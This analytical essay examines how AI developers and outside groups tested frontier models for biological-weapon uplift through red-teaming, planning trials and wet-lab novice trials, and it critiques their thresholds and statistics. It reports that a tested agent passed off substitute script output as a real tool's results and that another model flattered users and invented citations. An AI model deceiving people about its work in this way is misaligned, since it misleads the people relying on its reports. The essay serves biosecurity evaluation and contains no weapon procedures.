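Anthropic reported in May that Deloitte's red-teamers saw substantially more risk from Claude Opus 4 in certain parts of the path to acquiring a biological weapon, but only a modest improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. Both models still made critical errors that would have kept many people from succeeding.

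A model can substantially increase risk even if its advice would often fail. In an invented example, a person must complete all five steps of a project, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. If a model raises the chance of success at four steps from 50% to 90% but leaves the fifth at 5%, the overall chance rises about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.3%, though the project still nearly always fails. The remaining errors matter so much because if a later model also raised the fifth step to 90%, the overall chance would jump to 59%.

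Two of the exercises concerned higher thresholds, and their results were reassuring. Signature Science's experts wrote scenarios to test whether ChatGPT agent could help create novel biological threats, and rated none of the interactions "Critical", OpenAI's upper danger level. They found that the model was good at pulling together published literature but added little to existing resources for designing something new, feasible and dangerous. Anthropic's lone expert reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4, finding that it offered some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Neither result is much evidence about novices and known pathogens, which were the focus of the decisions the companies faced that summer.

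SecureBio's findings were more worrying. Eight of its staff tried ChatGPT agent and thought it was better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources, and roughly as good on other tasks. The two virologists, who had 6 and 10 years of hands-on experience with highly pathogenic human viruses, found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could handle a long, multi-part request in a single exchange. SecureBio considered some of these improvements qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious actor. Most of them sound like gains in convenience rather than understanding, though convenience could still matter to someone who would otherwise give up. This fits the benchmark results, where the agent failed the same hard virology questions as o3.

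OpenAI's seven experts used a helpful-only version of the agent and then filled in a survey. They reported an average success rate of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. This figure measures how well the agent did on the tasks they attempted with it, not danger or uplift. The experts rated its answers to knowledge and troubleshooting questions at about the level of a subject-matter expert. It did worse at operating software and carrying out tasks itself, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. Experts know what to ask and when to distrust an answer, so a novice might have had less success with the same model.

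### Help for people who already have experience

The seven experts expected substantial uplift, but mainly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. They thought an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to evaluate the model's output. Some details in that output were wrong in ways that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

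OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, who probably include that same undergraduate. Taken alone, the experts' view of inexperienced users is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold. But they added that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI also assumed, in its analysis of how an attack might unfold, that someone would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. Nobody can observe that kind of persistence in a session of three to five hours, so the experts had to guess about the point that mattered most for the threshold.

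The red-teamers' clearest finding supports the concern that a model could help *experts* create, modify and deploy known biological threats. Outside specialists who helped OpenAI map the possible routes to an attack had already identified this one. OpenAI says it put safeguards against it in place before launch, but the High threshold covers only the route that starts with novices.

Anthropic's later exercise also concerned expert use. According to Anthropic, the expert who tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November found that it made fewer critical errors "when interrogated by an expert user". Such a user may catch or prevent mistakes that a beginner would carry into the laboratory. In a still later card, Anthropic wrote that it thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift "well-resourced threat actors", who are not novices either.

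OpenAI separately tested people without a biology background and found that access to the agent had no large effect on their answers. But these participants used the product's web interface, presumably with safeguards on, so the result doesn't directly contradict the findings of experts who used a helpful-only model.

### How far to trust the judges

A red-teaming exercise has no control group working without the model, so an expert who sees a good answer has to imagine what a novice could have found with the older tools that each company uses as its baseline. Experts tend to fill gaps in an explanation without noticing, which would lead them to overrate the answer's value to a beginner. They may also underrate it by forgetting how long it took them to learn something that now seems obvious. OpenAI's survey asked the experts to compare the agent with other models and resources they knew,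 which helps a little, but they still made the comparison from memory.

The experts also judged only the *potential* for uplift. Nobody then tested their judgments by giving the model to a graduate student and an undergraduate and observing what they achieved. A developer could ask red-teamers to predict the results of a trial with novices and then score the predictions. That would show whether expert opinion is a decent substitute for such trials, which take far more time and money.

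With only one or two judges, it is also hard to tell whether a result reflects the model or the person assessing it. In May, Anthropic's lone expert thought Claude Opus 4 was no better overall than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but several of the company's outside partners said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Both opinions may have been right, since designing novel threats and acquiring known ones require different knowledge. A second and third judge on each question would have made this much easier to determine.

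The same difficulty came up with the next two models. In November, one expert judged some of Opus 4.5's ideas for enhanced threats to be credible, which the expert had not found with earlier models. Anthropic called this "a preliminary early warning sign". Three months later, it had more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers question Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that they generally agreed the model sped up research, but not that it could consistently produce novel insights. The results probably differed because "credible" is a lower bar than "novel", or because the single expert was easier to impress than the panel. It is unlikely that the newer model had lost the ability.

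Anthropic set no pass mark for the Deloitte exercise or the two-day expert exercises. It asked instead for a detailed report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully increase the risk. This is defensible because any number would have been somewhat arbitrary, but it lets the company decide after seeing the results how much risk is too much. In May, "substantially increased risk" in parts of the pathway was among the evidence for applying ASL-3. In November, credible ideas for enhanced threats did not lead to ASL-4. Both decisions may have been correct, but outsiders cannot check them without a stated rule.

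Outsiders also cannot read the reports. The companies published a paragraph or two on each exercise, and a full account of a model's knowledge of biological weapons would itself be dangerous. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post for the nonprofit NTI, Teran credits OpenAI for the transparency of its system card and outside red-teaming. That seems fair for the exercise with seven experts, whose hours and survey topics OpenAI disclosed, but less fair for the Signature Science exercise, where even the number of experts is missing. The companies could publish head counts, the spread of ratings and the points on which judges disagreed without helping an attacker.

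The exercises also overlap with the other biological evidence because some of the same firms worked on both. Deloitte staff red-teamed Anthropic's models, wrote its weapons-knowledge questions and graded its planning trial. SecureBio built several of the benchmarks it then used to test ChatGPT agent. Few people are qualified to do this work. But if a firm is wrong about which steps are hardest, the mistake could affect its questions, grades and opinions, and three results that seem to support one another would amount to only one piece of evidence.

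### What government testers found

Government testers might fill some of these gaps, because they can draw on secret knowledge of real weapons programs. Anthropic has said that it understands state-level threats poorly, partly because its access to information is limited. The US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Claude Opus 4 for biological and other dangers before its release. The May card describes the scope of their work but gives no results.

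Equally little has been published about the week CAISI spent red-teaming Claude Opus 4.5 and the week it spent on Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic states only that red-teaming by various third parties showed some increase in risk, but not enough to require further protections. It doesn't separate CAISI's opinion from the others. For Opus 4.6, it adds that other US government partners took part and that the testers looked for ideas a biology expert could act on.

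OpenAI was more specific about government testing of its safeguards. Over four rounds, the UK institute found seven attacks that could defeat the protections across many kinds of request, and OpenAI patched all seven. Because an attack either works or fails, the testers could count the successful ones, and OpenAI could publish the number without describing the attacks. Judging how much a model would help a weapons program doesn't produce a similar count.

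### What experts notice that fixed tests miss

Despite these weaknesses, red-teaming revealed things that the benchmarks did not. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had tied on Deloitte's knowledge questions, but Deloitte's red-teamers placed Opus 4 clearly ahead and found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor. The difference mattered because only Opus 4 got the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic doesn't mention hiding the models' identities from the red-teamers, so expectations may have influenced their judgments.

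Human testers also notice how a model fails. When ChatGPT agent could not install a biological design tool, SecureBio's testers saw it write substitute scripts and present their output as the tool's. They had seen o3 do something similar. An automatic grader might have marked the output wrong without revealing the deception, or might have accepted it. Partway through, the testers also noticed that the agent had apparently changed. It had begun to answer after a single burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long, and its scores had dropped below o3's. If no one had been watching, the drop could have been mistaken for a lack of ability.

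The panel that questioned Claude Opus 4.6 found that it flattered its users, invented citations and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. The last of these failures could make a correct answer much less useful to a novice. Such observations are probably the most reliable results of red-teaming, because the experts saw the failures happen and did not have to imagine how someone else would use the model.

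Anthropic used expert red-teaming unevenly in 2025. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an August addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, reports only automated tests and lists expert red-teaming among the resource-intensive work that the company skipped. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September, reports that Anthropic again used no outside red-teamers and compared the model's automated scores with those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which already had ASL-3 safeguards. The opinions that red-teamers formed over a few days in May therefore continued to influence decisions about models they had never seen.

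By February 2026, models had largely saturated Anthropic's automated tests for ASL-4, and the company had come to rely mainly on human trials and red-teaming to conclude that Opus 4.6 fell short of that level. Anthropic has also made some of the experts' opinions easier to compare. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for a later model, gives the experts' median rating of uplift as 2 out of 4, with none choosing the top rating. But MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, argues that most of Anthropic's case for ruling out a higher chemical and biological threshold depended on the model's failures in red-teaming, and that fewer than ten experts may have taken part.

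## Planning trials with human participants

A planning trial, the written form of an uplift trial, can measure how well novices do without the model, which red-teamers have to guess. Participants write a plan or laboratory protocol for something dangerous, with or without a model, and specialists grade the results. Nobody makes anything, so the trial is safe and fairly cheap, but it doesn't test laboratory skill.

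The 2025 trials gave good evidence that models help people write better plans, but not that the help was enough to produce a plan that would work. Anthropic's danger thresholds were poorly suited to distinguishing a workable plan from one that was only better.

### The first trials

In a trial published in early 2024, researchers at RAND, a US think tank, compared plans for a biological attack made by 36 people of varying expertise. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. In a trial published around the same time, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically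 significant.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites better models as the reason the company's results differed from those of a 2023 RAND experiment, which found no effect. Better models probably explain most of the difference, but not all of it, because RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, while Anthropic removed the safeguards from its own.

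Few companies followed up with human trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The institute was presumably counting only tests of current models, since OpenAI's 2024 trial was public. Even so, most of what outsiders knew in mid-2025 about how much a leading model could help someone plan a biological attack came from one company's trials with a few dozen people.

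### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It recruited them through Sepal AI and Mercor, two firms that supply contract workers to AI developers, and put them in groups of eight to ten. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards and could use its research tools, but got no advice on how to use them. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

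The controls scored an average of 25% ± 13. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13, 2.53 times the control average, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11, 1.70 times the control average. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the finished model. Every participant, with or without a model, made critical errors.

Anthropic did not say whether its ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors, and the strength of the result depends on which they are. If they are standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied, the 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the controls is about six times its standard error, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. If they are standard errors of each group's average, the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline. Standard deviations seem the more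 natural reading for groups this small, so Opus 4 probably did help a great deal with the written task.

### The arithmetic of the thresholds

From an analysis of possible attacks, Anthropic concluded that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Uplift here is the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's, so each line corresponds to a score. With the controls at 25%, the two lines are

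2.8 × 25% = 70%

5 × 25% = 125%

The Opus 4 group's 63% was seven points below the lower line, well inside the stated spread of 13 points. No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper line of 5 times the control score in this trial, because even a group whose members all wrote perfect plans would have scored 100%, or 4 times the control score. Anthropic could have predicted this from the previous round, for Claude Sonnet 3.7, in which the control groups of outside participants and Anthropic employees scored 24% and 27%.

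Anthropic also gave a second version of the upper line, "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining it. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%, which is impossible too. More likely, it means the assisted group's average score. In the Sonnet 3.7 round, Anthropic registered in advance that an average of 80% in that group would indicate ASL-3 capability, and that scores below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The group assisted by Opus 4 scored between those two lines and the group assisted by Sonnet 4 scored below 50%, which fits the different safeguards Anthropic gave the models. Plain scores would have been easier to interpret than the ratios.

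The ratios of 5 and 2.8 make more sense for the hypothetical "real-world" trial to which Anthropic originally tied them, where the outcome would presumably be success or failure. If one novice in a thousand succeeds unaided, a fivefold increase raises that to only five in a thousand. On a rubric that gives partial credit, people with only a search engine already earn a quarter of the marks, so their score can rise at most fourfold.

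Anthropic said it used similar numbers for the written trial in order to be conservative, since a real attempt would also require tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. Those obstacles probably would shrink a model's effect, but partial credit can hide a large effect. Suppose that a plan has five essential steps and that the average score is the chance of getting any one of them right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is then

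0.25^5 ≈ 0.1% for the controls

0.63^5 ≈ 10% for the Opus 4 group

A 2.5-fold difference in scores becomes a hundredfold difference in success. The hundredfold figure isn't a literal estimate, because mistakes cluster and every plan in the actual trial had critical errors. Still, a group's rubric score could rise by a factor of less than 2.8 while its chance of success rose by far more, so it's not obvious that the borrowed threshold was conservative.

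A ratio is also very sensitive to the control score. If the controls had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been 2.86 times the control score, and Opus 4 would have crossed the lower threshold. In a group of eight to ten, one or two unusually weak plans could lower the average that much.

Grading matters just as much. Anthropic first reported uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure was later 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic did not publish the rubric, the participants' backgrounds, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people who had access to a model.

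The measured uplift of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3", and this was part of its case for the higher safeguards. That seems a sensible reading of such a small trial. If the spreads are standard deviations, distinguishing a true uplift of 2.53 from one of 2.8 would take roughly 100 people in each group. With groups of eight to ten, the result would usually be inconclusive for any model whose true uplift was above about 2. The trial could rule out ASL-3 for a weaker model such as Sonnet 4, but it was likely from the start that it couldn't do so for a stronger one.

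Anthropic did not specify how far below the threshold a result had to be. In the previous round, it had treated a result of 2.1 times as far enough below, although the assisted groups' spreads were wider, at 20 and 21 points. It also warned then that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards, and the May decision matched that forecast.

The Sonnet 3.7 round also gave the clearest example of a high score for an unworkable plan. One employee using the model scored 91%, but Anthropic reported that no participant in either group produced a convincing plan free of critical failures.

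### Protocols written by trained biologists

Anthropic counted such failures directly in its next trials. In its November 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4.5, it asked biologists with doctorate-level expertise to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Because the participants were already trained, the trial was relevant to the higher CBRN-4 threshold but provides little evidence about novices.

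Anthropic registered two warning thresholds in advance. One was uplift, meaning an assisted-group score more than 2 times the control score, and the other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the control score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The control score was therefore about 34%, so the assisted group scored about one percentage point below the uplift threshold.

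An earlier group using Opus 4 had scored 49.8%, or 1.82 times its own controls' score. Scores rose a lot between the two trials but uplift rose only a little, because participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time also raised the controls' scores. Anthropic was right to compare each group with controls who had the same amount of time, but this comparison is another reason not to read much into a ratio just above or below a round number.

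In its February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the critical-failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8. It said that, after more analysis and expert advice, it thought the new figure better represented the bottlenecks people would face in carrying out a complex protocol. Opus 4.6 did not meet either threshold. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with a few partners instead of releasing generally, would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

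| Model used by the group | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Under 4.5 (2025 line) | Under 1.8 (2026 line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. At the old threshold, an average of 4.5 failures, a protocol has a 25% chance of each failure, so its chance of avoiding them all is 0.75^18, or about 0.6%. At the new threshold, an average of 1.8, that chance is 0.9^18, or about 15%. Reaching the new threshold is therefore a better sign that some people could write a working protocol, though the old one, which Anthropic had described as highly conservative, was better as an early warning.

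Anthropic changed the line before any model had crossed it, so it wasn't excusing a bad result. But because of the change, a result in April 2026 that would have been a registered warning counted as a pass. By then Anthropic was also treating the trial as evidence about known biological weapons, no longer state programs, because the protocol was already in the published literature. Its models already had safeguards against the use of known weapons, so crossing the line would probably have changed less.

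The Mythos Preview results come from 12 biologists with that model, ten with Opus 4.6 and six controls, all of whom had 16 hours of working time. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the controls', and the best had only two critical failures, but nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, with extra tools, and found that a trained biologist added little on this task to what the model could do alone. The model's own protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' 4.3, and all five scored at least as well as the middle of the human group.

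Other trials with trained biologists had similar results. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to devise novel biological workflows, and those with a model scored about twice as high as the controls. Expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours on plans involving a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic called this an uplift trial but described no control group. Instead, graders estimated how much the model had helped. They found technical gaps in even the best submissions.

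The same method gave a more worrying result in June 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5. In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed protection against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Anthropic reported that two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the trial had only six teams, and no team worked without the model for comparison. In a separate trial, five three-person teams wrote plans for catastrophic attacks, and every plan still had critical gaps.

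### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the largest study of novices on written and computer-based tasks, came from outside the developers. Its researchers were mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The study covers eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds answered short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without the models. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

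The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

It would be easy to put 4.16 next to Anthropic's 2.53 and conclude that the novice study found a bigger effect. If Anthropic's rubric scores are treated as chances of being right, the odds ratio for Opus 4 is

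(63 ÷ 37) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) ≈ 5.1

A rubric score isn't really a probability, so this comparison is loose, but it shows how much the choice of measure can change the apparent size of an effect.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. On SecureBio's private test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, respectively. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

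Beginners can evidently get expert-level answers from a model when someone gives them a well-written question. This partly fills the gap in SecureBio's case for VCT.

The novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score with models. A trial with human participants therefore measures both the model's capability and the participants' skill in using it, and uplift could grow without a new model if users became more skilled. However, novices with models beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, though some participants had found questions from that set posted online.

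The short-answer results come from only ten people, and every participant knew whether they were using a model. A few participants had experience evaluating language models, which a typical novice would lack. These weaknesses probably don't account for most of the effect, because the gaps on the virology tests are so wide.

The long virology design task was the only set on which models didn't help, and it was also the most like Anthropic's planning and protocol trials. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and suspect this turned the task from searching the literature into interpreting one source. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. If providing the paper does explain the result, much of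 a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and a trial's estimate of uplift will depend heavily on what the control group receives at the start.

About 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers go too far in taking this as evidence that current protections hardly hinder misuse, because the participants were answering test questions about methods that also have legitimate uses. Safeguards should recognize a request for a complete weapons plan more easily. The result does show that the uplift on these tasks did not depend on a special version of the model, whereas the uplift in Anthropic's trials may have.

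Participants in both conditions were overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without about 35%. Most participants with models tried to check the models' answers, but novices who are wrong more than half the time when certain cannot reliably tell which parts of a plan to trust.

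## Trials in working laboratories

Graders can find the mistakes in a written plan, but they can't tell from it whether its writer could do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial of laboratory work with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. They attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from scratch.

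Slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with models than without them. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its results make a very large one unlikely. Active Site published them in February 2026, too late to inform any of the 2025 ratings.

### How the trial worked

According to the trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. They matched the novices in OpenAI's High threshold fairly well.

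Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Active Site ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, giving each participant up to 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four weeks of full-time work.

Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The last was measuring RNA. Active Site gave participants goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff supervised safety but did not teach laboratory technique. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

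Both groups could search the web, watch videos, and read forums but not post in them. Active Site blocked email and messaging to prevent anyone from consulting outside experts. It also blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before Active Site randomly assigned them to a group.

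The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. Unlike red-teaming, the trial had a control group, and the researchers judged success by measuring biological products rather than by graders' opinions of a document. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for counting the virus as produced, but they did not yet know who had been in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favored either one.

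The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, partly funded the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.

### The results

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about three times in four.

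The success rates for single tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look somewhat better for the models.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

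The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is the best evidence in the trial that models helped, although the researchers ran enough comparisons that one or two might have been significant by chance.

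The researchers also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than 22 independent tests would provide, because the same people attempted every step, and a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

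### What nine completions can show

The main result depended on very few people. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people with models produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet-only group, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If two more people with models had done both, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have appeared to help.

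Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. The actual completion rate without models was about a third of the assumed rate, which reduced the trial's chance of detecting a real effect.

The researchers estimated afterwards that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. So the trial would probably have missed the effect even if models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished.

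The success rate with models was 0.79 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times as high, but they fit poorly with a fivefold increase.

Anthropic's thresholds for acceptable and significant added risk are 2.8 and 5 times the control group's result. Both are above the top of this interval, though 2.8 is only just above it. The comparison is loose because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and tested only part of the work needed to make a weapon. But its trial is much more like the real-world trial for which Anthropic devised the thresholds than a written plan is, and it suggests that the added risk from mid-2025 models was probably below both.

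The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). This is above 1 even though fewer people finished the sequence with AI than without it, because the calculation also uses the better results from other tasks.

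These pooled estimates deserve less weight than a registered outcome, because the researchers chose the method after the trial. The method also treats the effect on one task as evidence about the effect on another, which is reasonable, but models seem to have helped much more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though the trial doesn't establish one. The trial also can't rule out that small gains at each stage would add up over a longer project.

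### How participants used the models

People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used them. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the work itself probably didn't cause the first group's lower opinion of the models.

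Judging by the transcripts, the models' usefulness depended on the task. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with access to models requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

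| Forecasters | Median forecast with models | Median forecast, internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecast for the group with models was clearly wrong, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 completions and there were four. The forecast for the internet-only group implied about nine completions and there were five, a difference that chance could explain. The overall forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the view that about a quarter of novices with a model could do this work in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence against the expected uplift.

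The virologists were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so this may be due to chance, but it is relevant to Ho and Berg's argument that expert virologists don't see manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to start.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and surveyed them again, and 65 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The small change makes sense, even after such a surprising result, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker need not be a novice.

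The forecasters also estimated the risk of a large outbreak if a later trial found a 25% success rate with models and 5% without. Their median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

### The delay between testing and release

The trial was in its fourth week when OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Participants got access to GPT-5 on the day it was released. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, but the paper is dated February 18, 2026.

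One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and wrote an essay there about the trial's lessons. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, but a trial like this takes months, and four new leading models came out while this one was running. The author proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still a good guide. This would work only if companies can tighten safeguards on a model after releasing it, which they can't do once others have downloaded it.

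The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the essay's estimates of $0.4 million for building the virology test VCT and $2.9 million for the question collection that includes ProtocolQA. According to the essay, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four people more than a year. The essay recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards can take months to develop.

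This supports the companies' decision to act in 2025 without waiting for a bench trial, although the same essay says the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

### Two smaller studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). All ten could use the internet, and five chosen at random could also use ChatGPT running o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The task was a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to make a harmless protein.

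On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the later results partly reflect human advice.

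Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and don't claim a statistically significant effect. They conclude that the task was too easy to show much uplift, since most of the internet-only group eventually managed it. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group finished its core sequence. Uplift is easiest to detect when a fair number of people working without a model succeed and a fair number fail, but that level of difficulty is hard to find without running large pilots first.

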